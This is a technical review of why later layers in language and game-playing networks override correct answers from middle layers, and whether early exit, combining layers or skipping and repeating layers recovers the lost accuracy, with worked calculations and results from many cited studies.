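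The wording of a request can affect whether a model keeps an early correct answer. In *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-32B had to identify which numbered dot a line would hit. The correct digit, 1, briefly ranked first in the middle layers under three of four wordings. It kept its lead, with a final probability of 94%, when the wording prompted the model to recall a concept. When the wording asked for a visual judgement, late layers replaced it with 5, the answer people tend to give. Because the correct digit was always 1, a general bias toward that digit in the middle layers could explain part of its early lead.

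Researchers studying letter counting, user opinions, irrelevant text and conflicts between pictures and words have so far published net changes or selected errors, not counts of both spoiled and repaired answers. Datta and colleagues, for example, applied the lens only to prompts that the model had answered wrongly, which excludes answers that late layers repaired. Researchers who have saved the reading at a chosen layer and the final answer for every question could supply both counts without running the model again.

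## Why would training produce layers that overwrite correct answers?

Training adjusts the weights of every layer to reduce the average error in the network's final output, regardless of what a middle layer would have answered. A late layer that spoils some correct answers can therefore persist if it improves enough other answers. Researchers have proposed several reasons why such layers arise, and more than one may apply to the same network.

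### A habit that pays on average

Sandmann and colleagues blame a prior for the chess network's forgotten puzzles, and studies of counting and of edited pictures offer similar explanations. A small calculation shows how training could produce one. Suppose a network chooses between two answers, and z is the log-odds of the right one (the natural logarithm of its probability divided by the other's). The training loss for one case is

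loss = −ln P(right) = ln(1 + e^(−z))

Before a certain late layer, z is +1 in every case. The layer then pushes towards the answer that is usually right. This raises z by 2 in the 95% of cases where that answer is right and lowers it by 2 in the 5% where it is wrong.

| | Before the layer | After it, ordinary cases | After it, rare cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of the right answer | 1 | 3 | −1 |
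| Probability of the right answer | 73% | 95% | 27% |
| Loss | 0.313 | 0.049 | 1.313 |

The average loss after the layer is 0.95 × 0.049 + 0.05 × 1.313 = 0.112, about a third of what it was before, so training will keep the push. Yet accuracy falls from 100% to 95%, because the push puts a wrong answer ahead in the exceptions. The push lowers the loss as long as exceptions make up less than about 21% of cases.

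A layer that strengthened whichever answer was already ahead would do even better than the one in this example, with a loss of 0.049 in every case, so training should produce that layer instead if the network can learn it. A push towards the usual answer makes more sense if the earlier layers' answer is often wrong, or if the late layer can't distinguish the rare cases from the usual ones. The calculation shows only that an override can survive training, not that training must produce one.

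The chess network fits the calculation, since its last layer has a higher loss than the layer before it on forgotten puzzles but a lower loss on average. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) measures the effect of the last MLP in the language model GPT-2 Small on 204,800 tokens of Wikipedia text. It groups the tokens by how many of seven "consensus" neurons were active. These neurons, which are single units inside the MLP, tend to be active together when the text is predictable. On average, the MLP raised the probability of the correct next token by 18.7 percentage points when none of the seven was active, and lowered it by 2.0 points when all of them were.

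In that predictable group of 77,950 tokens, the MLP moved the correct token into first place 7,674 times and out of first place 3,530 times. So overrides happen in ordinary text without any misleading prompt, but this MLP corrects about two predictions for each correct one it overrides. The fall in average probability is no reason for training to remove the MLP either, because the loss depends on the logarithm of the probability. Raising a token from 0.1% to 1% reduces the loss by 2.3, while lowering one from 90% to 85% adds 0.06.

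Some neurons in this MLP act much like a prior. Five of them push towards common words such as "the", "in" and "and". Silencing these five raised the model's perplexity by only 0.2%, while silencing ten others that mostly suppress wrong candidates raised it by 1.3%. On 20 factual prompts, Balogh also silenced the 20 neurons that an attribution method had identified as storing each fact, and the probability of the right answer rose by 8 points on average. Balogh attributes this to the neurons pushing towards common words and suppressing a fact that attention has already supplied. The test is small, but it shows a late component making correct answers less likely in the way the calculation describes.

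If late priors cause overrides, late layers should move answers towards what is common in the training data. For ordinary text, *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* found the opposite. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens made up more than 75% of the top readings after the first layer but only about a third of the final predictions. Later layers replaced these early guesses with words that fit the context. This is evidence against a general late preference for common words, but weaker evidence against a prior that depends on the input, since a prior for two legs can act only after the network has identified an ostrich. A better test would use pairs of inputs in which the usual answer is right in one and wrong in the other, because a prior should push both towards the usual answer.

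### Neurons that control confidence

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The models typically kept 72 to 95% of their accuracy, though changes to the first layer, and in Pythia also to the last, ruined the output. From these and other measurements, they propose four overlapping stages of inference:

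1. The first layers join tokens into words and names.
2. Layers up to about the middle work out features of the text, with little progress towards a prediction.
3. From the middle on, many components together turn these features into candidates for the next token.
4. The last layers adjust the resulting probabilities.

The last stage is a good place to look for overrides. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, multiplied each neuron's output weights by W_U to see which tokens' scores it raises or lowers. After the midpoint of GPT-2 Medium, more and more neurons raise the scores of a group of related tokens, such as years. At the end, suppression neurons, which lower the scores of such a group, become much more common. The pattern was nearly the same in five copies of the model trained from different random starting points, and similar in Pythia.

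Suppression neurons are active far more often when the next token belongs to the group they suppress. For example, a neuron that lowers the scores of years is active where a year is plausible, and a year often follows. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that many promoting and suppressing neurons, each somewhat unreliable, together give a better estimate than any one of them. A researcher who examines only errors and finds a late neuron lowering the right answer's score may therefore have found something that also happens when the model succeeds.

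Suppression neurons lower the scores of some tokens but not others, so they can change which token scores highest. Lad and colleagues link these neurons to earlier reports of models switching from a correct token to a wrong one in the final layers.

Entropy neurons instead write into directions of the residual stream that have almost no direct effect on the logits through W_U. But they make the state longer, so the final LayerNorm divides everything by a larger number. If a neuron doubles the length of the state, logits of 4 and 2 become 2 and 1, and the probability of the leading answer falls from 88% to 73%. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) found such neurons in models of up to 7 billion parameters. In GPT-2 Small, they write almost entirely into about a dozen of the 768 dimensions.

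Hedging of this kind can lower the average loss because confident errors raise it so much. Suppose a model gives its preferred answer 99.9% and an entropy neuron reduces this to 95%. The loss rises by 0.05 when the answer is right and falls by 3.9 when it is wrong, so the neuron helps if the model is wrong more than about 1.3% of the time. Stolfo and colleagues observed this pattern in GPT-2 Small, where one neuron slightly increased the loss on correct predictions and prevented very large losses on wrong ones.

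An entropy neuron shrinks all scores by the same factor, so it can't reverse the order of two answers, and in the experiments the top prediction rarely changed. It still changes the probabilities, which can mislead a researcher who measures them instead of ranks. For example, the probability gap that Datta and colleagues used for letter counting would change even if the ranking stayed the same.

Stolfo and colleagues also describe token-frequency neurons, which shift every score according to how common the token is:

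new logit of v = old logit of v + c · (ln f_v − average of ln f)

Here f_v is the share of token v in the training text, and c depends on how active the neuron is. This can change the top answer. If a wrong answer is 100 times as common as the right one and c is 0.5, the log-odds shift by 0.5 × ln 100 = 2.3, which lowers the right answer's probability from 80% to 29%.

The neuron that Stolfo and colleagues examined most closely, in Pythia 410M, lowers the scores of common tokens and raises those of rare ones. They infer that the rest of the model predicts common tokens too often, and that the neuron corrects for this. A neuron with the opposite effect would explain why models fall back on common numbers when they count.

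If confidence control causes the overrides, it should act on whichever answer is ahead, so right and wrong answers with the same lead at a middle layer should lose it about equally often. If a prior that favors common answers causes them, unusual answers should lose their lead more often, whether or not they are right.

### Layers that take back what earlier layers wrote

Some components respond directly to what earlier ones have added. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) studies an attention head in the second-to-last layer of GPT-2 Small. After the words "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" because the word has just occurred. The head attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely. Removing everything the head does except this suppression preserved 76.9% of its effect on the output.

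In sentences that introduce John and Mary and then break off after "Mary gave a bottle of milk to", the same head lowers the score of the correct answer, "John", because that name has already appeared. Researchers who had looked only at such sentences saw a head that consistently favoured the wrong answer, but across ordinary text it reduces the model's loss. It is a real component that behaves like the late layer in the calculation above, although the model can still complete the sentence correctly because three other heads copy "John" to the output.

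Components like this complicate both lens readings and ablation. In an example from *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), an early component adds x to a token's logit, and a later one adds −0.7x in response. If x is 5 and a competing answer has a logit of 2, the lens shows the first answer ahead by 3 between the two components. After the second component, the first answer's logit is 1.5, so it trails by 0.5.

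A later component that removes 70% of whatever an early component writes can appear to override a correct answer. If the early component adds 5 to the correct answer's logit, only 1.5 remains after the later component acts, which is less than a competing answer's 2. But the 5 was always provisional, and the 2 may not be provisional in the same way. Ablation is also misleading here, because removing the early component leaves the later one with nothing to remove, so the final logit falls by 1.5 instead of 5.

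Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. When McDougall and colleagues removed the three copying heads in the sentences about John and Mary, weaker suppression by two later heads accounted for 39% of the compensation. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers remove one attention layer, another increases its effect, and that some later MLPs partly undo what earlier layers have written. It concludes that a layer's direct effect on the logits can't be interpreted without accounting for these MLPs.

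*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, September 2026) reports that neighbouring layers routinely partly cancel each other. It compares the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream, averaged over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, a layer's vector has a cosine similarity of about −0.2 with the previous layer's. If the two vectors are equally long, the second removes about a fifth of the first. Layers further apart show no such opposition.

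The models learn this cancellation during training. In OLMo 7B, it was absent after 5% of training, had appeared by 21%, and grew stronger after that. It also depends on the earlier layer's output, since scaling that output up made the next layer oppose it more. The next layer reverses some directions almost completely and strengthens others by about half. The MLPs do most of the reversing.

Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer adds several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit. For example, at the last token of "1,808,202", a layer might add "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next could remove the wrong ones. They did not test this idea. If it is right, a correct answer that ranks first at only one layer may be one of several candidates, which the next layer removes by mistake.

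Cancellation between neighbouring layers does not explain the reported overrides well. If it caused them, right answers would vanish one layer after they appear, mostly in the first two-thirds of the network, where the cancellation is strongest. But in the chess example, the mating move kept its lead through 14 layers and lost it in the last. The GPT-2 family shows no such cancellation, yet GPT2-XL did worse at its last layer than at an earlier one when its prompts contained false labels.

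*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) reports a similar division in Llama 3.1 70B. In much of the first half, what a layer adds tends to point against the existing residual stream. From the middle on, it tends to point the same way, strengthening what is already there. These averages come from only ten mathematics problems and could hide a few late components that point against the stream.

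### Context that arrives late

An attention head can copy only what earlier layers have already written at other positions. Gao and Gao found that in the Qwen3 models, the upper layers copy labels from the examples only after the middle layers have recorded each example's class. The model can classify the new review by its ordinary meaning without these records, so a middle layer can favour the ordinary answer before the examples take effect.

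Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer at the earlier tokens of a text and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network made almost no difference, so most of the information that later tokens copy from earlier ones is ready by the middle. The contribution of the attention layers also drops sharply around that point.

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* used a different kind of patching in Pythia-6.9B. The researchers took a state from a film-review question, whose answer is "positive" or "negative", and inserted it while the model answered a multiple-choice question. The model still replied with a letter from A to D when the state was inserted in early layers, but replied "positive" or "negative" when it was inserted in later ones. By the later layers, the state had settled which answers were possible, though not necessarily which was correct. In the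 review task, the lens favoured "positive" on average until the last layer, so an early lead for "positive" may be a default the model has not yet revised.

The effect of misleading context depends on whether it arrives before or after the answer starts to form. A user's opinion reaches the last position of Llama-3.1-8B before the layers in which the answer forms, so it prevents the right answer from gaining a lead. False labels in GPT-J take effect after the middle layers have begun to separate right answers from wrong ones, and accuracy then falls. If late arrival causes this drop, blocking late attention should restore the answers and blocking late MLPs should not. This happened in GPT-J, but neither intervention helped in GPT-NeoX.

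Late arrival explains when the answer changes, but not why the copied answer replaces the correct one. Training must also have made copying strong, which it would do because repeated patterns are common in text and usually continue. Copying therefore also improves predictions on average. This explains little about chess, where every square is visible from the first layer and no information needs to arrive late.

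### Answers lost on the way to the output

A network can compute an answer but fail to output it. *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) describes such failures in models that answer factual questions in several languages. Most layers represent the fact in a form that doesn't depend on the language, and only the last layers convert it into a word in the target language. If this conversion fails, the model answers a question incorrectly in one language even though it answers the same question correctly in another. Bypassing the last layers with a linear map improved accuracy. This improvement suggests that the fact was often present in the failing runs, which the correct answer in another language doesn't prove by itself because it comes from a separate run.

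Conversion seems to be hardest at the start of an answer. For facts with multi-token answers, *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* found that the first token needs more layers than the second and third. Once the model has written "New", for example, "York" is easy to predict. An error in the first token can also commit the model to the wrong name.

If a model failed to convert an answer rather than overwriting it, a probe should still be able to read the answer through the final layer, and the lens should not have ranked the correct output word first at any layer. The counting models fit this description fairly well. In Garcia's experiments, the final state still contained the count, but in a direction that the output step barely used. The chess network does not fit, because its own policy head, applied at layer 12, gave the mating move a probability of 88%, so the move was already in a form that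 the output step could use.

Conversion failures could persist through training for the same reason that a prior does. Errors on a language or type of question that is rare in the training data add little to the average loss.

### Training on people's preferences

Post-training often includes learning from pairs of answers in which people or other models preferred one. A common method is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. Its loss is

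loss = −ln σ(β · m), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here m is the increase in the preferred answer's log-probability during training minus the increase in the rejected answer's, and β is a constant. A larger m always lowers the loss, which is 0.127 at β · m = 2 and 0.018 at β · m = 4. The method therefore keeps rewarding greater confidence, even on questions about facts the model doesn't know.

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, September 2026) compared five base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions, counting wrong answers to which the model gave a probability of at least 95%. The base models made between 38 and 104 such errors, and the post-trained versions made between 560 and 2,061, or 10 to 35 times as many. Some of the increase came from the chat format, but three of the post-trained models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors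 as their base models when given the same plain prompts.

Huang and colleagues read the layers of Mistral-7B with the logit lens. The top token had almost no lead over the next one in the first 85% of the layers, and then its lead grew to more than 4 logits within three layers. A large lead had to appear somewhere, because the researchers had selected answers that ended with at least 95% probability, so the jump doesn't show that late layers cause errors. Confident correct answers show the same curve, and so do the base model's few confident errors.

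They also describe the correct name as suppressed, because it ranked first in only about 4% of the confident errors. But their own probes trained on the middle layers did not find the correct name either, so the model probably had not computed it in most of these cases.

There is better evidence that DPO itself raises confidence. Huang and colleagues capped the quantity β · m, with a lower cap where the original model was uncertain, and trained Mistral-7B for several passes through the same data. After eight passes, the capped version made 1,559 confident errors and the ordinary one made 2,409. The capped version also kept its accuracy at 47.6%, while the ordinary one fell to 43.8%. Prolonged preference training can thus reduce a model's accuracy. However, the experiment compared two versions of a model, so it doesn't show that late layers discard correct answers that middle layers had computed.

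Post-training does not seem to be the main cause of overrides, because base models show them too. GPT-J, GPT2-XL and GPT-NeoX, which had no post-training, all did better at an earlier layer when the labels were false. In Kumarappan and Mujoo's experiments, base models also gave in to social pressure at least as often as tuned ones in most comparisons.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared the internals of base and post-trained models. They copied states from true statements into false ones and recorded which layers and positions affected the verdict. The resulting maps for the base and post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B correlated at 0.98 or higher. The direction that separates true from false statements was also very similar. Entropy neurons were largely the same in both versions, so they can't explain why post-trained models are more confident.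 Post-training seems to change how strongly a model commits to an answer more than where it stores its knowledge.

### Where the overrides occur

The table shows where in the network the main effects reported so far occur, including several cases where the right answer may never have ranked first. Depth is easiest to compare as a share of the whole network, because when Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps between a shallow and a deep Qwen model, layers at the same relative depth matched best.

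| Case | Component | Depth | Was the right answer ahead earlier? | Cause that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess puzzles, Leela | MLP | Last layer in 63% of forgotten puzzles | Yes | Prior |
| Ordinary text, GPT-2 Small | MLP | Last layer | Yes, for 3,530 tokens | Prior or suppression |
| False labels, GPT-J | Attention | Second half | Judging by average accuracy | Late context |
| User's opinion, Llama-3.1-8B | Attention | Layers 12 to 18 of 32 | No | Context, but before the answer forms |
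| Irrelevant text, four models | Attention | Late layers | Not measured | Context |
| Letters in a word, Qwen2.5-3B | Both | Last two layers | Not reported | Prior or conversion |
| Repeated words, Llama-3.2-3B | MLP | Layer 26 of 28 | Yes, on a list of ten | Prior |
| Lists of eleven items, Qwen2.5-32B | Mostly MLP | Late layers | It gained probability and then lost it | Prior or conversion |
| Edited pictures, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Not identified | Late layers | Only according to a probe | Prior or conversion |
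| Confident factual errors, Mistral-7B | Not separated | Last 15% | Rarely, if ever | Missing knowledge, with post-training adding confidence |

When something in the prompt misleads the model, the switch to a wrong answer comes through attention, often starting in the middle layers. When nothing in the prompt suggests the wrong answer, the switch tends to come from MLPs near the end of the network. Attention's role in the first case is less informative than it looks, because a misleading prompt can affect the final position only through attention.

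The late MLPs might overwrite correct answers by pushing towards a prior or through suppression neurons, and their location is consistent with both. The counting errors are weak evidence for a prior, because some models gave the same number almost regardless of the true count. A fixed push towards a familiar number would produce this pattern, whereas neurons that only reduce the top answer's lead would not settle on the same number each time. In GPT-2 Small, however, the neurons that suppress candidates matter more to the model's performance than those that push towards common words.

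Cancellation between neighbouring layers happens too early in the network to explain most of these cases, and they can occur without post-training. Several of the remaining causes can affect the same answer. For example, copied labels and the ordinary meaning of words both do so in the late layers of the Qwen3 models.

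## Does stopping early or combining layers recover the lost accuracy?

Any-layer accuracy is the share of questions that at least one layer gets right. It is an upper limit, because a real system has to choose a layer, or a mixture of layers, without knowing the answer. The exit rule that Kaya and colleagues tried on an image classifier closed only a small part of the gap between the full network's accuracy and this limit.

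A rule for choosing layers affects accuracy only where its answer differs from the full network's:

gain = overrides undone − late rescues lost

To gain accuracy, a rule must either tell overrides from rescues or work on a task where overrides are more common.

### Choosing where to stop

The simplest rule is to take every answer from the same layer, chosen beforehand using labelled examples. This helps GPT-J when the prompt contains false labels, but it would hurt the chess network, whose second-to-last layer solves fewer puzzles than the full network.

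Kaya and colleagues also used a confidence threshold, which lets the stopping point vary from question to question. The system returns the first answer whose probability reaches the threshold and skips the remaining layers. If none does, it returns the last layer's answer.

*BERT Loses Patience* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2020) uses agreement between layers, instead of confidence, to decide when to stop. Its method, PABEE, keeps a counter that starts at zero. The counter goes up by one when a layer gives the same answer as the layer before it, and returns to zero when the answer changes. The network stops when the counter reaches a preset number, called the patience.

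An invented example shows how the rules differ. Each question has two options, A and B, and A is always correct. The system can read two middle layers and the last layer. The table gives the probability of A at each of these layers and the answer under each rule, with a confidence threshold of 90% and a patience of 1.

| Question | Layer 12 | Layer 20 | Last layer | Full network | Always layer 20 | Confidence | Agreement |
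|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 60% | 85% | A | A | B | A |
| 2 | 52% | 58% | 20% | B | A | B | A |
| 3 | 40% | 35% | 85% | A | B | A | B |

On question 1, layer 12 gives the wrong answer a probability of 93%, so the confidence rule stops there. On question 2, the middle layers rank the right answer first, but its probability is too low for the rule to stop, so the rule continues to the last layer and returns the wrong answer. No threshold gets both questions right, because it would have to be above 93% for question 1 and at most 58% for question 2. Kaya and colleagues had the same problem as in question 2, since the correct answers their networks lost had an average probability of only about 30%.

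Agreement gets both of these questions right but fails on question 3, a late rescue in which two middle layers agree on the wrong answer. Such errors may be common, since *Wrong Before Right* found that the middle layers of many language models temporarily favour the wrong answer.

Zhou and colleagues give a condition under which agreement should improve accuracy on questions with two options. Let p be the error rate of the final classifier, q the error rate of each earlier one, n the number of earlier classifiers and t the patience:

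n − t < (1/(2q))^t · (p/q) − p

Under the formula, a patience of 4 is enough for 12 earlier classifiers that are each wrong 20% of the time to together beat a final one that is wrong 10% of the time. But the formula multiplies error rates as if the classifiers made their mistakes independently, and neighbouring layers often make the same mistakes.

PABEE's measured gains were small. On ALBERT, a small language model, a patience of 6 raised the average score on a standard collection of language tasks from 80.4 to 80.9 and made the model run 1.57 times as fast. At equal speed, stopping when layers agreed was more accurate than stopping at a confidence threshold. On the related model BERT, however, scores fell by 0.1 to 0.9 points on the three tasks reported. Because PABEE also trains the network together with a classifier at every layer, part of the improvement may come from the training instead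 of the stopping rule, as in the experiments of Kaya and colleagues.

### Exits designed for speed

Most research on early exit aims to save computation, so it treats the full network's output as the standard to match. By that standard, exiting early with a correct answer that later layers would have overwritten counts as an error. *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (2022) stopped computing each token once confidence passed a threshold and measured how much the resulting text differed from the full model's. In one news summary, a lower threshold produced text that differed more from the full model's but scored better against the reference summary.

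Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, measured how much computation newer models could save by stopping early. Their test system stopped once a layer's output was similar enough to the final output, which a real system could not know without running every layer. If accuracy on MMLU was allowed to drop by up to 5 points, Llama-2-7B could skip 4.7% of its layer computations, Llama-3-8B 0.2% and Qwen3-8B 0.1%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b could skip 7.3%, so newer models do not always save less. Because the system stops only when a layer's output resembles the final output, it is unlikely to recover a correct answer that the final layers overwrite.

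In Qwen3-8B, the plain logit lens rarely gives the same token as the full model before the last few layers. *Layer-Level Control of Language Model Execution in Agent Frameworks* (2026) compared each layer's top token, out of the entire vocabulary, with the model's final choice on 5,000 prompts. They matched on 1.4% of prompts at layer 24, 32% at layer 32 and 78% at layer 35, the second to last. These figures measure agreement, not accuracy. But using layer 35's token instead of the final one would change the answer on only 22% of the prompts, so it could raise accuracy by at most 22 percentage points, and only if every change were a correction.

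Stopping early is also harder for longer texts, because errors build up from token to token. In *One Size Does Not Fit All*, a 24-layer model took every token from layer 12. Retraining the output step for that layer reduced perplexity from 178 to 16, but the text still became incoherent after about nine tokens. Early-exit systems therefore usually keep the full network available for tokens that the middle layers can't handle.

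### Stopping early when the context may be wrong

Early exit is most likely to help on prompts with false examples, because accuracy on these prompts can fall in the late layers. A user who knew that the examples were false could delete them instead. The harder problem is that the same system will also receive useful examples and can't always distinguish them from false ones.

In *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (first appeared October 2025), Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues check the probabilities of the permitted labels at each layer and stop the model when the highest one reaches a confidence threshold. If no layer reaches the threshold, the system discards the context and runs the full model on the question alone. The researchers do not allow exits in the first half of the network because the early layers often gave wrong answers high probabilities.

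They chose the threshold by comparing answers with and without the context:

loss = error of the early-exit system with context − error of the full model without context

On a single question, the loss is 1 if using the context turns a right answer into a wrong one, −1 if it does the opposite, and 0 otherwise. The average loss is the risk. Users set a tolerance ε for this risk and a probability δ with which they are willing to see the guarantee fail. A statistical procedure called Learn then Test checks candidate thresholds on a set of labelled questions and selects one for which

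P(risk ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

This holds for new questions drawn from the same mix of good and bad contexts as the labelled ones.

Learn then Test requires losses between 0 and 1. Earlier work met this requirement by replacing negative losses with zero, which ignores the benefit of good context. Suppose that on 100 questions the context corrects 20 answers and spoils 15. The true risk is (15 − 20)/100 = −0.05, but with negative losses set to zero it becomes 0.15, and a tolerance of 0.05 would rule out a system that is better than using no context. Wynn and colleagues instead rescale both sides:

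new loss = (loss + 1)/2 and new tolerance = (ε + 1)/2

With a tolerance of 0.05, the new limit is 0.525, and a system meets it exactly when it meets the original one.

The main experiments tested four Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on eight classification datasets, which covered sentiment, hate speech, news topics and question types. The examples had correct labels in half of the prompts and swapped labels in the other half. The researchers replaced the usual label words with arbitrary ones such as "river" and "stone", and the instructions stated what each word meant. A model that followed the swapped examples therefore contradicted explicit instructions, so its answer was more clearly wrong than in the experiments of Halawi and colleagues. In a ninth task, the older model T5-Large answered questions about passages that either contained the answer or only seemed to.

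The average risk stayed within the chosen tolerance for all models and tasks. With false examples, stopping early beat the full model on most datasets across a wide range of thresholds. With correct examples, the accuracy lost by stopping early depended on the dataset. On some datasets, at least one threshold kept 95% or more of the accuracy gained from correct examples while still beating the full model on false ones. On others, protecting against false examples meant losing more of that gain.

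The guarantee covers only the average, so gains on helpful contexts can offset losses on harmful ones. Wynn and colleagues measured the risk on false examples separately and found that it could exceed the tolerance, even with the more cautious method that sets negative losses to zero.

Meeting the guarantee also doesn't show that the system recovered answers from its middle layers, because a system that ignored all context would have a risk of exactly zero. The comparison with the full model on false examples is better evidence of recovery. On the passage task, the system discarded the context for 3.0% of questions with misleading passages and 0.9% of those with useful ones. When it discarded a misleading passage, running the question again without the passage gave a better answer than exiting early at a middle layer on 71% of those questions.

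### Averaging and voting over layers

Instead of choosing one layer, a system can combine several. The simplest combination averages their probabilities:

P(answer) = (1/n) · Σ_l P_l(answer)

In the invented example, the averages for A are 51%, 43% and 53%, so averaging gives the same three answers as the full network. It still gets question 2 wrong because the last layer is much more confident than the two layers it overrides. A majority vote ignores confidence, so it gets question 2 right, but it gets question 3 wrong because only the last layer had the correct answer.

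A system can also learn a weight for each layer from labelled examples. Putting all the weight on the last layer reproduces the original network, so the best weights do at least as well as the original network on those examples. They can still do worse on new questions, especially if overrides are less common there. A single set of weights also can't fit every question when the balance between overrides and rescues varies from one question to another.

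Combining layers has a clearer benefit for confidence. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, studied whether language models' probabilities match how often their answers are right, a property called calibration. They sorted answers into ten groups by confidence and computed the expected calibration error:

error = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − average confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total number of answers. If a model gives 100 answers with 40% confidence and 60 of them are right, its error is 20 points. Raising the confidence to 60% brings the error to zero but doesn't change which answers are right.

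On multiple-choice questions, Llama-3.1-8B had a calibration error of 4.6 points in English and an average of 23.1 in 14 other languages. In most of those languages, calibration was best a few layers before the end. For each language, Zhou and colleagues therefore averaged the probabilities from the layers that were better calibrated than the last one. This reduced the average calibration error of Llama-3.1-70B from 23.5 to 6.1 points. The method requires some labelled questions in every language.

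The number of right answers did not change because the method always keeps the last layer's answer. It uses the other layers only to estimate how likely that answer is to be right, and the estimate falls if a middle layer favours another option.

The new confidence scores did separate right from wrong answers better. For a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the chance that the right one had the higher confidence rose from 65% to 79%. *HalluTracer* (2026) reports a similar improvement for a score that estimates whether an answer is true. Averaging that score over every layer predicted truthfulness better than the best single layer in all 18 conditions, by 0.6 to 5.2 points on the same kind of measure. A system could use such scores to decide when to decline a question or do more computation. But the scores don't identify the right answer, since knowing that one answer to a four-option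 question is probably wrong still leaves three to choose from.

Middle layers can be more useful than the last one even when later layers haven't overwritten a correct answer. Search engines find texts with similar meanings by comparing text embeddings, which are vectors that each represent a whole text. Skean and colleagues reported in 2025 that embeddings from middle layers often work better than those from the last layer, with gains of 2 to 16%. The last layer specialises in predicting the next token, so its embeddings may be less suitable for comparing texts even when every prediction is right.

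The advantage of middle layers also depends on whether the text comes from the prompt or was generated by the model. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), Qwen3-14B's states for prompt text matched those of an image model best in the middle layers, but its states for generated text did not. For generated text, averaging over all layers worked about as well as using the best single layer.

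### Skipping and repeating layers

Early exit always removes the network's final layers. A more flexible approach can skip or repeat any layer, using a different pattern for each question. Li, Li and Zhou (2025), in *Skip a Layer or Loop it?*, searched for such patterns in six models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The search runs the model with one pattern, checks whether the answer is right, and uses the result to choose the next pattern.

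On ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the search raised all six models to 95.8% accuracy, from starting points between 24.8% and 76.0%. But the search uses the known answer to recognise success, so lucky guesses raise its score just as they raise any-layer accuracy. Eleven independent guesses among four options would include the right one 95.8% of the time, and the search allowed 200 attempts, according to *Dr.LLM* (Heakl, Gubri and colleagues, 2025). The attempts are not independent, but the score is still weak evidence of what a usable system could do. On the easiest mathematics problems, the search raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 10% to 84%. These problems are not multiple choice, so luck explains less of the gain.

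A usable method has to choose which layers to skip or repeat without knowing the correct answer. Heakl and colleagues trained a small classifier for each layer to decide whether to skip, run or repeat it, using 4,000 patterns found by searches that used the correct answers. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.25 points on new questions from the same collections as the training examples and fell by 0.85 points on eight other benchmarks.

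In a follow-up, *Skip a Layer or Loop It?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) trained a separate small network, PoLar, to read the question and choose the whole pattern in advance. On the easiest mathematics problems, the search that used known answers raised Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy from 37.7% to 85.0%. On another set of problems of the same difficulty, PoLar raised it from 51.1% to 54.6%. The researchers also report 74.5% for PoLar with five attempts, compared with 65.2% for five ordinary attempts. A problem counts as solved here if any attempt succeeds, so these scores again depend on knowing the answer.

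In *Dynamic Routing as a New Dimension for Test-time Versatility of LLMs*, Štefánik, Kadlčík and colleagues (2026) retested PoLar and Dr.LLM on seven newer models with 7 to 31 billion parameters. They trained both methods on 490 questions from the MMLU subjects covered by the test. PoLar learned to leave the layers almost unchanged and matched the standard model's accuracy, while Dr.LLM lowered average accuracy from 66.0% to 62.3%.

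The paper's own method uses the ten solved examples already in each prompt to search for a pattern that raises the average probability of their correct answers, then applies that pattern to the new question. A second rule accepts the resulting answer only if the model's confidence in it exceeds its confidence in the standard answer by a set margin. Average accuracy rose by 1.4 points, and about two-thirds of the total gain came from one weak model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

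| Method | Uses the answer? | Test | Standard model | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2025 | Yes | ARC-Easy, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 76.0% | 95.8% |
| Search, 2026 | Yes | Easy mathematics, Llama-3.2-3B | 37.7% | 85.0% |
| PoLar | No | Easy mathematics, Llama-3.2-3B | 51.1% | 54.6% |
| PoLar | No | MMLU, seven models | 66.0% | 66.0% |
| Dr.LLM | No | MMLU, seven models | 66.0% | 62.3% |
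| Pattern from solved examples, with confidence margin | No | MMLU, seven models | 66.0% | 67.4% |

Voting over patterns helped the weak DeepSeek model much more. With 15 patterns, each from a different subset of the solved examples, its accuracy on MMLU rose from 24.2% to 41.2%. On visual puzzles from ARC-AGI, written out as text, a similar vote raised its accuracy from 27.1% to 54.0%. These votes combine separate runs of the network, not readings from different layers of one run. In the stronger Qwen3-8B, voting lowered accuracy on both tests, including a drop from 73.3% to 69.9% on the puzzles.

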